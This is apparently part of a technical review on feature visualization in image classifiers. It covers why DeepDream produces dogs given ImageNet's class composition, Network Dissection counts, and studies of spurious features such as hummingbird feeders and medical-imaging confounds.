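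Zhao and colleagues measured realism with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower scores are better. Across seven regions of the human brain, their FID ranged from 137 to 178, compared with 189 to 256 for an earlier diffusion method. For artificial networks, they mainly show examples, including a unit for insects on green plants and a transformer unit whose subject remained unclear. They warn that biases in the training data of CLIP and the image generator may carry over into the pictures.

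*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-made constraints can introduce outside biases, and that methods which guide a diffusion model with text lose information when they reduce images to a prompt. It proposes EnergyDPS as a replacement for both. Such proposals are hard to compare because, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski note, the field still has no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is to people.

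### Vision transformers

Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same Fourier method to four networks and found that a vision transformer gave more abstract and diffuse pictures than three convolutional networks. They attribute this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. But Fel and colleagues found that this type of method produces excess high frequencies on transformers, so some of the difference may come from the visualization. The same doubt applies to the dots and stripes that Zhu and Cangelosi found in the transformer's first two layers, which they interpret as evidence that these layers detect fine texture.

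Even with better constraints, images from transformers can still be hard to interpret. Participants in Fel and colleagues' study found a transformer significantly harder to interpret than two convolutional networks. VITAL scored well on transformers by CLIP's measure, but its ViT-L-32 images for "scorpion" and "water snake" did not clearly show either animal.

Part of the problem may be the choice of units. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to visualize the six units that contributed most to a prediction. ResNet-50's pictures scored 0.92 out of 1 for how well they preserved that prediction, while a vision transformer's scored only 0.11. Replacing the units with the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the transformer's score to 0.99 but lowered ResNet-50's to 0.83. The image constraint was MACO in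 every case, so it can't explain the transformer's improvement.

A picture can also excite its target far more than any natural image without being a good example of what the target represents. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) ran gradient ascent through a 40-layer vision transformer and a model that predicts brain activity from it. The optimized images became more complex from one visual area to the next, as expected from neuroscience. However, for a region that responds to faces, the optimized image produced about four times as much predicted activity as a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent interpret these images as adversarial stimuli that exaggerate what the region responds to.

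### Networks that need almost no constraint

Engstrom and colleagues avoided constraining the picture by changing how they trained the network. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, an inner optimization looks for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the weights $\theta$ are then adjusted to lower the loss for that altered image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]$$

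One experiment compared a robust ResNet-50 with a standard one by maximizing the activation of single units in the last layer before the class scores. The optimization started from noise and from random photographs, with no blurring, penalties or random shifts. The standard network produced images that looked much like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. The robust network produced recognizable features, and a given unit produced the same concept from different starting images. That concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, so it was not an artifact of the optimization.

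The earlier weighted sum suggests why. A network with thousands of tiny weights in no visible order would be easy to fool, so robust training favours weights that respond weakly to such fine patterns. Gradient ascent then has to make larger, more coherent changes to raise an activation. Engstrom and colleagues tested a related prediction by altering one photograph to match the activations of another while trying to keep the change small. A small change was enough for the standard network, but the robust network required one much larger than any used in its training.

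Optimizing a photograph only until the chosen unit exceeded all others in its layer could also add that unit's feature to the image. This put stripes or red limbs on animals and left the rest of the photograph recognizable. The process resembles a short DeepDream run on one unit, but with hardly any of the noise that a standard network would produce.

Robust training moves the outside assumption into the network rather than removing it, as Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge when they call robustness a "prior" on the features that a network learns. A robust network is usually less accurate than a standard one and may not use faint patterns that the standard one would. Its pictures are good evidence about its own features, and later researchers used such networks to look for spurious features. But the pictures can't show what a standard network learned from the same photographs.

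### Whether a motif comes from the network or the constraint

Suppose an auditor examines a channel that detects dark round spots in a network trained only on photographs of machines. Gradient ascent on the pixels would probably produce spots. If the auditor instead optimizes the input to a generator trained on ImageNet, the easiest way to produce spots may be to draw a dog's eyes and nose. The auditor might then conclude that the network's training data contained many dogs, when the dogs came from the generator's training data. A generator can also hide a feature the network did learn, such as a watermark, because it may be unable to draw something absent from its own training data.

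The risk that a constraint adds its own content to the image depends on how much detail it carries over from other images. Random shifts carry over nothing. The average spectrum in MACO and the colour correlations in *Feature Visualization* come from photographs, but they are averages that contain no objects. Fifty reference photographs, a trained generator, or a start image that already contains the feature can supply entire objects. Szokalski and Modrzejewski needed generated start images of this kind to get readable results.

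DeepDream's starting photograph is a weak prior. It provides natural colours, edges and broad shapes, and determines which features are active at the start. But unlike a generator's training set, it is a single image that the auditor can inspect and replace. If dogs appear in dog-free photographs of clouds, leaves and buildings, they must come from the network's weights, because the photographs, random shifts and octaves didn't supply them.

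## Recurring motifs and the composition of the training set

When DeepDream adds dogs to photographs that contain none, the training images are a natural place to look for the reason, because a network's weights come from its training. In their June 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that the network had trained mostly on pictures of animals and so tended to interpret shapes as animals.

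"Mostly animals" is too strong a description if it refers to the ImageNet challenge set. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, the organizers' workshop slides (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), lists 358 classes of instruments (including tools, furniture and machines), 90 of coverings, 58 of structures and 27 of food. Together these make 533 of the 1,000 classes, so animals account for fewer than half unless the groups overlap substantially. The set does contain an unusual number of dogs, most of which were added because of a single decision in 2012.

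### Why ImageNet gained so many dogs

For the first ImageNet challenge, in 2010, the organizers drew classes at random from ImageNet's categories and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 classes, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that are hard to locate within a picture. In 2012, Russakovsky and colleagues report, they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds. That brought the number of breeds to 120, which suggests there had been about 30 before.

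They wanted to test fine-grained classification, meaning the ability to tell apart classes that look much alike. The challenge's web page, ImageNet (2012), announced a new task that year on 120 kinds of dog. A program received a photograph with a box around one dog and had to state, for each kind, how confident it was that the dog belonged to it. This side task used only about 200 training images per kind. The main task, on which GoogLeNet trained two years later, used every image of the same 120 classes. (Not all of them are breeds. The organizers' list of the easiest dogs includes the dhole and the African hunting dog, which are wild species.)

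The task was hard. *Fine-grained Categorization*, one team's summary of its entry, explains that different breeds can look nearly the same while dogs of one breed vary a lot. Deng and colleagues scored each kind by average precision, which is 1 when a program ranks every dog of that kind above all others. The mean score across submissions ranged from 0.79 for the African hunting dog to 0.03 for the soft-coated wheaten terrier.

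Hertzmann (2020), in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, says that earlier fine-grained datasets had covered birds and styles of clothing, but does not explain why the organizers chose dogs. Hawranke and Scherffig, in their essay *Hallucinating canines*, suggest that dogs appealed because they are cute, which is a guess. They add that kennel clubs have standardized the breeds, making them easier to classify, which is a plausible reason for the choice.

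### Image share, class share and feature share

Hertzmann puts dogs at 12% of the challenge set. This is exactly their share of the classes (120 of 1,000) and close to their share of the training images, which can be estimated from the totals that Russakovsky and colleagues give. The training set has 1,281,167 images, with at most 1,300 per class. The 880 non-dog classes therefore have at most 1,144,000 images, so at least 137,167 must be of dogs. The 120 dog classes can have at most 156,000, so dogs make up between 10.7% and 12.2% of the images.

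Differences in class size add almost nothing to the explanation. Hawranke and Scherffig also point out that five of the ten largest classes are dogs, but the largest, the Yorkshire terrier, has 1,300 images, only 1.5% more than the average of 1,281.

Image share and class share coincide here only because the classes are nearly equal in size. The two can diverge widely, as they do for cars. According to *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), ImageNet has 12,455 training images of cars in 10 classes, such as "sports car". Stanford Cars, a specialist dataset, has fewer images but divides them into 196 classes by make, model and year. A network trained on ImageNet therefore processes more car images than one trained on Stanford Cars, but has to distinguish far fewer types of car.

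A dream doesn't depend directly on either share, because DeepDream uses only the network's weights. It can reflect only the fraction of a layer's channels that respond mainly to one kind of object, called here the feature share. If the feature share of dogs in GoogLeNet's module 4c matched their class share, about 61 of its 512 channels would respond mainly to dogs.

There is reason to expect more than that. A single cue, such as a pair of red claws, will usually separate a lobster from a teakettle. The 120 kinds of dog form 7,140 pairs, many of which differ only in the set of the ears, the length of the muzzle or the texture of the coat, and the network needs detectors for these variations. The training loss gives a rough idea of the pressure this creates. For one image it is

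$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose that partway through training the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for everything except dogs, where it recognizes a dog but is unsure of the breed and manages only 0.3. The loss is then 0.105 for an ordinary image and 1.204 for a dog. With dogs at 12% of the images, they account for 61% of the total loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce that total, so at this stage most of it would go towards telling dogs apart.

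The numbers are invented, and one result seems to contradict them. The ten classes with the most errors in the 2012 classification task include no dogs. Ladles come first, with an average error of 88% across the submissions, followed by hatchets and spatulas. However, programs had five guesses per image in the task, which they do not get in training. Five guesses help with dogs, because a program can name five similar terriers and probably include the right one. A difficult class also leads to new detectors only if its images share a consistent pattern, and ladles may share little beyond a handle and a curve.

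McCaig and colleagues make the same argument without numbers, writing that the emphasis on dog breeds tuned a large portion of the network's capacity to dogs' faces and parts. Hawranke and Scherffig give an example, channel 460 of module 4c, which they call a "dog neuron". Neither group counts such channels, so the share of features devoted to dogs remains a conjecture in both works.

The fine-grained task may also explain why dreams contain many dogs' heads but few whole dogs. One of the 2012 teams, quoted in an article by the digital-art organization Rhizome (2015), concentrated on heads because a dog's body takes too many shapes to detect reliably, and searched for circles to find eyes and noses. That team designed its detector by hand, but a network that learns its own could well rely on the same parts for the same reason.

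### Dreams from networks with other training data

If the dogs in DeepDream images come from ImageNet, they should disappear when the training data change. Several people tested this in 2015, and their results broadly agreed.

Mordvintsev and colleagues ran the zooming version of DeepDream, starting from random noise, on a GoogLeNet trained on MIT's scene dataset, Places205, and got images full of architecture. McCaig and colleagues used a network trained on CompCars, a car dataset, and got car parts. *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (2015), a recap by one of DeepDream's makers, links to side-by-side comparisons of networks trained on ImageNet, Places and CompCars. It also praises Josh Nimoy for training new networks on new datasets, which it calls the way to get more out of the method. Nimoy published some of his results in the essay *Deepdream: Avoiding Kitsch*. The blog post *Scary Brains and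 the Garden of Earthly Deep Dreams* (2015) reproduces one of them, an image made from a Cindy Sherman photograph using a network trained to classify people's gender.

How much these comparisons prove depends on what else changed. *Introducing DeepDream Architect* (2015), a blog post written largely as a comic dialogue, is helpful because it gives the settings for each picture. The blogger put the same photograph of Columbus Circle in New York through two GoogLeNets. The Places205 network produced small houses, walking trails and wind turbines, while the ImageNet network turned trees into dog-like birds and put eyes in the streets. But the settings differed too:

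| | Places205 network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 4c, 3×3 branch | 4d, 3×3 branch |
| Octaves and ratio | 10, 1.2 | 4, 1.4 |
| Steps in total | 100 | 40 |
| Width of the smallest copy | 19% of the original | 36% of the original |

The ImageNet and Places runs used the same architecture, photograph and number of steps per octave, but they differed in the layer, the octaves and the total number of steps. Any of these differences can change the motifs. The ImageNet network also added a building like a capitol to the park, so buildings are not unique to Places.

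The gallery *Investigation of Different Nets and Layers* allows a cleaner comparison because viewers can see the same layer of the same architecture under different training data. It covers GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet and on Places, and AlexNet trained on Places, on Flickr photographs and on Oxford Flowers, with separate pages showing all the layers of a network. The Flickr network was fine-tuned, meaning its training started from the weights of an earlier network instead of arbitrary ones, so it can retain features from the earlier dataset. The same may be true of any network with a small training set, since fine-tuning is common for such networks. *Introducing DeepDream Architect* reports that the sets in use by July 2015 included 8,000 images of flowers, 27,000 of faces and 137,000 of cars, compared with about 2.5 million of places.

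All of these displays show selected pictures. Nobody counted how many dreams contained a dog, and impressions are unreliable. For example, in the comments under *Scary Brains and the Garden of Earthly Deep Dreams*, the blogger first wrote that dreams never contained cats, then retracted this after enlarging a dream image to two or three times its size and finding something like a lion.

Even so, the comparisons make it very unlikely that DeepDream or GoogLeNet's architecture produces dogs regardless of the training data. They provide much less evidence about the effect of proportions, because the networks' training images differ in nearly every respect. A network trained only on cars could hardly produce spaniels, but none of these comparisons varies the share of one kind of object while keeping the rest the same, so they can't show whether a network trained on 3% dog images would produce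 fewer dogs than one trained on 12%.

### Counting detectors

Network Dissection, the check on learned features that came up in connection with lower and higher layers, replaces impressions with counts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. They then scored every channel $k$ against every concept $c$:

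1. Find the threshold that the channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
2. Enlarge the grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Compare this region, $M_k$, with the region $L_c$ that people marked for the concept, and compute

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The score, "intersection over union", is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. A channel counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This standard is loose enough that a channel can pass as a dog detector even though four fifths of its region lies on other things. For example, if the channel's regions total 1,000 pixels, the dog regions total 2,000 and the overlap is 200, the score is 200/2,800, or 0.07.

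Bau and colleagues applied network dissection to networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and on two versions of Places. In the last convolutional layer, networks trained on Places had detectors for more distinct concepts than networks trained on ImageNet. They suggest this is because a scene consists of many objects, so detecting objects helps a network recognize the scene. The follow-up *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports the same ordering. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in training, because three AlexNets trained on Places205 from different random initial weights ended up with similar numbers of detectors.

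The effect of the training task was even clearer in an AlexNet that learned to colour black-and-white pictures. It developed almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input never contained colour. Bau and colleagues hypothesise that channels come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. This is a better-supported version of the idea behind the dog explanation, except that the concepts a task requires need not be the ones its labels name. For example, one channel in an earlier network trained on scenes detected table lamps, although the labels in Places are for scenes such as kitchens and living rooms, not lamps.

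The counts are also a reason for caution in interpreting DeepDream images. Channel 225 in module 4e of a GoogLeNet trained on Places365 responds to horses and dogs. A network trained to recognize scenes can evidently have a dog detector, even though DeepDream images from related networks show arches and pagodas.

The main statistic in *Network Dissection* can't measure what share of a layer's features represent dogs, because it counts each concept once. Fifty channels for dogs and one for cars would count as two "unique detectors". Measuring the share would require the number of channels per concept, and even that number depends on using channels as the unit. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they lost 80% of the unique detectors, although the rotated layer carried the same information. Such a rotation doesn't change the sum of squared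 activations that DeepDream maximizes, so the same dream can come from a layer with many countable detectors or with few.

### Coarse and fine labels

If the argument about breeds is right, finer labels should produce more features. Two studies are relevant, though both measured accuracy rather than examining the features.

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, trained networks on altered versions of ImageNet and tested how useful the learned features were for other tasks. Training on 127 classes instead of 1,000 lowered mean average precision in PASCAL object detection by only 2.8 points and improved performance on some other tasks. Features learned from a subset of classes that required no fine-grained distinctions also transferred well. Most of what makes ImageNet features generally useful therefore seems not to depend on learning to distinguish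 similar classes, such as breeds of terrier.

This result is consistent with the argument about breeds, because PASCAL has a single class for dogs, and a network with no detectors for telling one terrier from another could score just as well. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that a network would hardly learn about dogs at all without the breed labels.

*Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) trained networks on fine labels, tested them on coarse ones, and concluded that fine labels help a network learn more features. The benefit shrank as the number of coarse classes rose from 5 to 20, and was negligible above 15. The proposed explanation is that a network trained on many broad classes already has to learn most of the features it needs. ImageNet has hundreds of classes besides the dogs, so by this reasoning the breed labels might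 have added little that helped GoogLeNet tell dogs from everything else. They could still have added detectors used only to tell breeds apart, which a test on coarse labels would miss.

Merging the 120 dog labels into one, keeping all the images, and retraining the network would test whether image share or class share matters more. Dogs would still make up 11% or 12% of the images but only 1 of 881 classes. If they then faded from the dreams, that would indicate that class share matters more.

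### Missing household objects and ubiquitous eyes

ImageNet's class list is public, so we can use it to test whether recurring motifs reflect the composition of the training data. The classes are nearly equal in size, so each group's share of the classes is roughly its share of the images. The last column of the table below follows the descriptions by Hertzmann and Rhizome.

| Kind of object | Classes out of 1,000 | In dreams from ImageNet networks |
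|---|---|---|
| Instruments, including household objects | 358 | Household objects seldom |
| Dogs | 120 | Very often |
| Vehicles | 67 | Often |
| Birds | 59 | Often |
| Structures | 58 | Often |
| People | 3 | Very seldom |
| Eyes | 0 | Nearly everywhere |

The group of instruments probably includes the vehicles, as it does in WordNet, which leaves 291 classes for everything else in it. If motifs followed the shares, these objects would turn up more than twice as often as dogs. They don't, and the most common motif of all has no class. Judging by the pictures alone, an outsider would have concluded that ImageNet contains few tools and utensils, and would have been badly wrong. (Rhizome's article made a mistake of this kind about people, supposing that the set had no human classes. It has three, one of which is "scuba diver", and people also appear in photographs with other labels.)

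Hertzmann's tentative explanation is that animals share visible parts and household objects don't. All birds have eyes and beaks, whereas a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common. Deng and colleagues' counts in the table include 130 classes of canines and 59 of birds, so an eye detector is useful for at least 19% of the classes, not counting cats, monkeys and lizards. A detector for the ribs of an umbrella is useful for one class, or 0.1%. On this account, dreams reflect how common a part is in the training images, which is hard to judge from the labels.

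The rival explanation is that DeepDream amplifies features with high gain, regardless of how common they were in training. In the two-feature model, one feature's share of the objective rose from 10% to 93% in ten steps purely because of its gain. Eye features may simply be easy to excite, because an eye is a compact, high-contrast pattern, a dark disc in a lighter surround, that almost any blob in a photograph faintly resembles.

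If shared parts explain why eyes are prominent, eyes should stand out after only a few steps, and also in versions of DeepDream that don't square the activations. If high gain is the reason, their lead over other features should be small at first and grow with the number of steps. McCaig and colleagues observed that long runs push every region towards some strongly activating feature, which favours high gain, but they didn't measure the gains or the lead.

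For dogs, the explanations may not even be rivals, because fine-grained labels could themselves raise the gain. To give the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9, the network needs a difference of about 2.2 between their scores (the natural logarithm of 9). If the photographs of the two classes differ by a distance $d$ along the direction that separates them, and the response is linear, then

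$$\text{gain} \;\ge\; \frac{2.2}{d}$$

A gain of 0.11 is enough to distinguish a lobster from a teakettle when they lie 20 units apart, but two terriers that lie 2 units apart require a gain of 1.1. The network must therefore respond steeply to small differences between classes that look alike. This doesn't prove that the middle-layer detectors that produce the dreams have high gains, because the argument applies to the final scores, and the layers after 4c could supply the steepness.

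Some of the imbalance may also come from the viewer. People recognize a face from two dark circles and a patch of fur, but a fragment of a spatula looks like a stripe. A DeepDream image could therefore contain many parts of household objects that viewers don't recognize.

### What a recurring motif is evidence of

*Scary Brains and the Garden of Earthly Deep Dreams* reports that Nimoy's essay confirmed that the training set was filled with dogs, birds and pagodas. The class list does include dogs and birds, but no ImageNet class has more than 1,300 images, so even a class made up entirely of pagodas would be only about 0.1% of the set. Many of the best-known pictures came from the Places205 network, where the average class is still only about 0.5% of the images. Pagodas may also appear in photographs with other labels, but the claim that they filled the training set looks like an inference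 from the dream images.

A motif that recurs across many unrelated photographs is good evidence that the chosen layer responds strongly to that pattern. Bau and colleagues' results make it reasonable to suspect that detecting the pattern also helped the network with its training task. Neither point establishes that the training set was imbalanced. Suppose an auditor finds wheels in nearly every dream from a network with unknown training data. The data might contain too many cars, a few cars divided into 196 models that the network had to tell apart, or a balanced mixture of cars, bicycles, prams and tractors, all of which have wheels. Only the first is a shortage of other images, and adding such images might do little about the second. A high gain could also have produced the wheels without any of the three.

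An auditor who sees a wheel motif knows to ask the network's developers how many training images contain wheels and how many labels depend on them. In 2015 anyone could look up the answer for dogs, and the published class list did more than the pictures to convince people that the training set explained the dog motif.

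## Objects that appear together in the training data

ImageNet's class list shows how many photographs are labeled "dumbbell", but not what else they contain. In their June 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues showed four images they had generated for this class from one of their own networks. All four contained muscular arms along with the dumbbells.

The optimization that produced these images started from random noise and increased the network's response to the dumbbell class, so they were not DeepDream images. Arms in a DeepDream image made from a middle layer would show that the layer detects arms, but not that the network associates them with dumbbells.

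Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They offered this as a guess, starting the sentence with "Maybe", and gave no count of the training photographs. The guess also assumes more than it needs to, because arms could get into the picture even if most of the photographs had none. If each thing in a photograph counts as separate evidence for a class, the presence of an arm should raise the dumbbell score by about

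$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P(\text{arm} \mid \text{dumbbell})}{P(\text{arm} \mid \text{other class})}$$

Suppose arms holding something appear in 30% of the dumbbell photographs and 4% of the others. An arm then raises the score by ln 7.5, or about 2.0, so gradient ascent on the score will tend to add one. The absence of an arm lowers the score by only about 0.3, so the network would still recognize most dumbbells lying on a rack. The problem would therefore be hard to detect from the network's accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

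An auditor could count how often arms and dumbbells appear together, but only after thinking to check for arms. ImageNet labels only one object per image, so the other objects have no labels to count. Pairing all 1,000 classes with the 1,197 concepts used in Network Dissection would give almost 1.2 million pairs to check. Optimized images can help the auditor choose which pairs to count.

### Amplifying a feature in photographs that contain it

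Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched systematically for pairs of objects that appear together. They call a feature "core" for a class if it is always part of the object, and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it, like the fingers in photographs of band-aids. They used a robust ResNet-50, because gradient ascent on a robust network produces changes that people can recognize, and examined the 2,048 units in the layer just before the class scores.

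1. Take the training images that the network assigns to the class, average each unit's activation over them, and multiply this average, $\bar r_j(i)$, by the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects unit $j$ to the class score. The product is the unit's average contribution to the score. Keep the five units with the largest contributions.
2. For each unit, find the five images assigned to the class that activate it most, and make heatmaps of the regions responsible.
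3. Starting from those photographs, change the pixels by gradient ascent to raise the unit's activation further.
4. Show the photographs, heatmaps and amplified versions to five workers on Mechanical Turk, along with a description of the class and three sample images. Each worker judges whether the pattern belongs to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. If most choose one of the last two, the feature is spurious for that class.

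The third step can resolve an ambiguous heatmap. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the amplified photograph showed that the unit responded to the wires.

Singla and Feizi examined 232 classes, most of them among the easiest or hardest for existing networks. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features (five per class) spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Some of these judgments depend on what counts as part of the object, since a space bar hardly ever appears without the rest of a keyboard. Spurious features were also more common in fourth and fifth place than in the first three, so examining only five features per class probably misses some.

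*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) applied the same procedure to the other 768 classes. Workers judged 468 of 3,840 features spurious, or 12%, compared with 14% in the first study, so choosing easy and hard classes had not distorted the first result much. Across both studies, 357 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had at least one spurious feature. One unit, which probably detects mountains, was spurious for the classes of Alpine ibex, marmots and skis, but core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes. The problem therefore lies in the weights that connect the unit to certain classes rather than in the unit itself, and a picture of the unit alone does not show those weights.

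### The effect on accuracy

A feature that people consider irrelevant may have little influence on the network's answer. To measure the influence, Singla and Feizi added noise to the part of a photograph where the feature was active:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $\sigma$ is its strength, and $m$ is a mask made from the unit's activations, with values near 1 where the unit responds and near 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each value of $z$ by the corresponding value of $m$. For each class, they used the 65 training images in which the feature was most active. A second group of workers compared the heatmaps of the strongest and weakest images in each set. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that both showed the same thing.

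A standard ResNet-50 recognized drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise at $\sigma = 0.25$ leaves a photograph's content easy to see, but it reduced accuracy by at least 41.5 points when added to any of the spurious regions, such as water. When added to core regions, such as the bird's head, it reduced accuracy by at most 4.6 points. Drakes were an extreme case, but in 34 of the 93 affected classes, the drop from some spurious feature exceeded the drop from some core feature by at least 20%. This criterion is lenient because a single pair of features can meet it, and a class with two spurious and three core features has six pairs.

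On average, noise on spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on core regions. This is a poor result for networks that should depend mainly on the object. The effect of noise on spurious regions also varied widely between classes. The ResNet-50 classified both triumphal arches and ostriches perfectly in the unaltered test images, but strong noise ($\sigma = 2$) on the spurious regions reduced its accuracy to about 40% for arches and almost to zero for ostriches.

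The masks are a weak point in this test. They are soft and don't follow the outlines of objects, so noise intended for the water may also cover part of the duck. The total amount of noise also differs between masks, though Singla and Feizi found similar trends after making it roughly equal.

Singla and colleagues compared 42 networks in their extended version of the test. They found that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, and that robust training made ResNets more sensitive to them. A robust network might therefore rely on a feature that a standard one mostly ignores, so any pattern found in the robust network has to be tested for separately in the standard one.

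They also tried to correct the problem in training, by adding noise outside the core regions and penalizing the network for responding to small changes there. Accuracy with noise in those areas rose by 12 points, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly. They did not aim to remove context entirely. When the glare of a flame hides a matchstick, the flame is reasonable evidence that a matchstick is present.

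### When the companion is enough by itself

The noise test shows that a network loses accuracy when noise obscures a companion object, but not whether the companion alone would produce the class label. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a feature "harmful" only if it produces the label on its own. Their main example is the hummingbird feeder, which appears in full in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and in part in another 15%. Several ImageNet networks classify a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird, so a companion can evidently be sufficient for a class even when most of the class's training images don't contain it.

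They argue that ranking single units by their average contribution, as Singla and Feizi did, can miss a feature of this kind. Suppose a feeder adds 4 to the hummingbird score in 15% of the images and nothing in the rest, while a bird's head adds 1 in every image. The head ranks higher because its average contribution is 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the feeder. But the feeder's contribution has a variance of 2.04 across the images, compared with 0 for the head's.

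Neuhaus and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They applied it separately to each class, after multiplying the 2,048 activations by the weights for that class. The class score then splits into one contribution per component:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

For each of the 128 most variable components, they optimized an image to maximize $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ while limiting the total change to the image. They started from uniform grey because a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder would still contain the bird after amplification. If a feeder appears on grey without a bird, and the network still classifies the image as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification. They kept the ten components per class whose images gave the highest confidence in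 that class, and one person examined these for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. A second person then checked the components marked as spurious, which reduced their number from 337 to 322.

| | Singla and Feizi | Singla and colleagues, combined results | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes examined | 232 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Features per class | 5 single units | 5 single units | 10 combinations of units |
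| Optimization starts from | Photographs | Photographs | Grey |
| Judges | 5 crowd workers | 5 crowd workers | 1 researcher, then a second check |
| Spurious features | 160 | 630 | 322 |
| Classes affected | 93 | 357 | 233 |

Neuhaus and colleagues reported a lower total mostly because their standard was stricter, requiring the optimized image itself to show mainly the companion. The totals do not estimate the same quantity. The earlier studies, using their own robust network, had found no spurious feature for "hummingbird", "freight car" or "koala", but Neuhaus and colleagues found one for each.

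They then looked for real photographs that contained the companion without the object, by sorting the nine million pictures in OpenImages by the component's value. Four networks, three of them standard, all labeled pictures of graffiti "freight car", pictures of eucalyptus and other plants "koala", and pictures of bees at a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Pictures of fountains were classified as fireboats because jets of water are more common in the fireboat photographs than in the fountain photographs. This confusion would remain even if the two classes had the same number of images.

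The search also showed that the human judges' label, "bird feeder", was too narrow for what the network detects, though it was a reasonable name for what they had seen. Many of the pictures returned for "hummingbird" showed red flowers instead of feeders. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, but the optimized image also had floral features, and parts of a feeder imitate flowers.

Neuhaus and colleagues used these searches to build a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They computed an AUC (area under the curve) for every class. For hummingbirds, this is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird score than a randomly chosen photograph of the companion alone. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.63 for their robust network, 0.80 for a recent convolutional network and 0.85 for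 a vision transformer, all trained only on the 1,000-class set.

The robust network's low score is partly a selection effect. Its component values determined which photographs were considered, and a photograph qualified only if at least two of four networks, including the robust one, had misclassified it. Networks that had no part in the selection provide better evidence, and they also scored below 1. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore blame the training set more than any one network. This is plausible, but nobody retrained a network without the feeder photographs to confirm it.

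In their comparison of label sets, the same vision transformer scored 0.92 if it first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection and 0.85 if it did not. ImageNet-21k has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Giving these things their own labels may help a network separate them from the objects they appear with, but ImageNet-21k also has many more images, and either difference could explain the gain. Some associations persisted, such as the one between flags and "flagpole".

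Neuhaus and colleagues also propose a repair that requires no new training. It subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\}$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for the class. In the robust network this raised the average AUC from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Most standard networks improved by 0.02 or less, with almost no change in accuracy. The repair removes known associations and can't find new ones.

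In 2025, Flovik also used his weight edits to test features that several classes share, without having to search for unusual photographs. One feature in his autoencoder was active for both churches and petrol pumps, and the photographs that activated it most contained tower-like shapes. Accuracy on petrol pumps fell when he weakened the feature and rose when he strengthened it. Weakening it hardly affected accuracy on churches. Flovik concludes that the network recognizes some older, column-shaped pumps largely by this shape, whereas churches have other identifying features, such as steeples and stained glass. The column is part of such a pump, so the feature isn't spurious for that class by Singla and Feizi's definition.

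Less expectedly, accuracy on chainsaws rose slightly when Flovik weakened the tower feature. A tower apparently lowers the network's chainsaw score, which Flovik calls a spurious negative correlation. Optimized images are badly suited to showing this association, because maximizing the chainsaw score would at best produce an image without towers, and a viewer would have no reason to notice their absence. However, he demonstrated the effect on a network with only ten classes.

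### Measuring changes in medical images

In medicine, it can be dangerous for a network to rely on objects that merely happen to appear alongside what it is meant to detect. Singla and colleagues cite a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. It performed poorly on scans from other hospitals.

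Medical researchers have used optimized images to study convolutional networks, often judging the results by eye. *COVID-19 lung CT image segmentation using deep learning methods* presents a DeepDream image from a network that marks infected areas in lung scans, and reports an apparent difference between the patterns for infected and healthy tissue. *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks* applies activation maximization to individual filters, and notes that few people had done this for medical segmentation.

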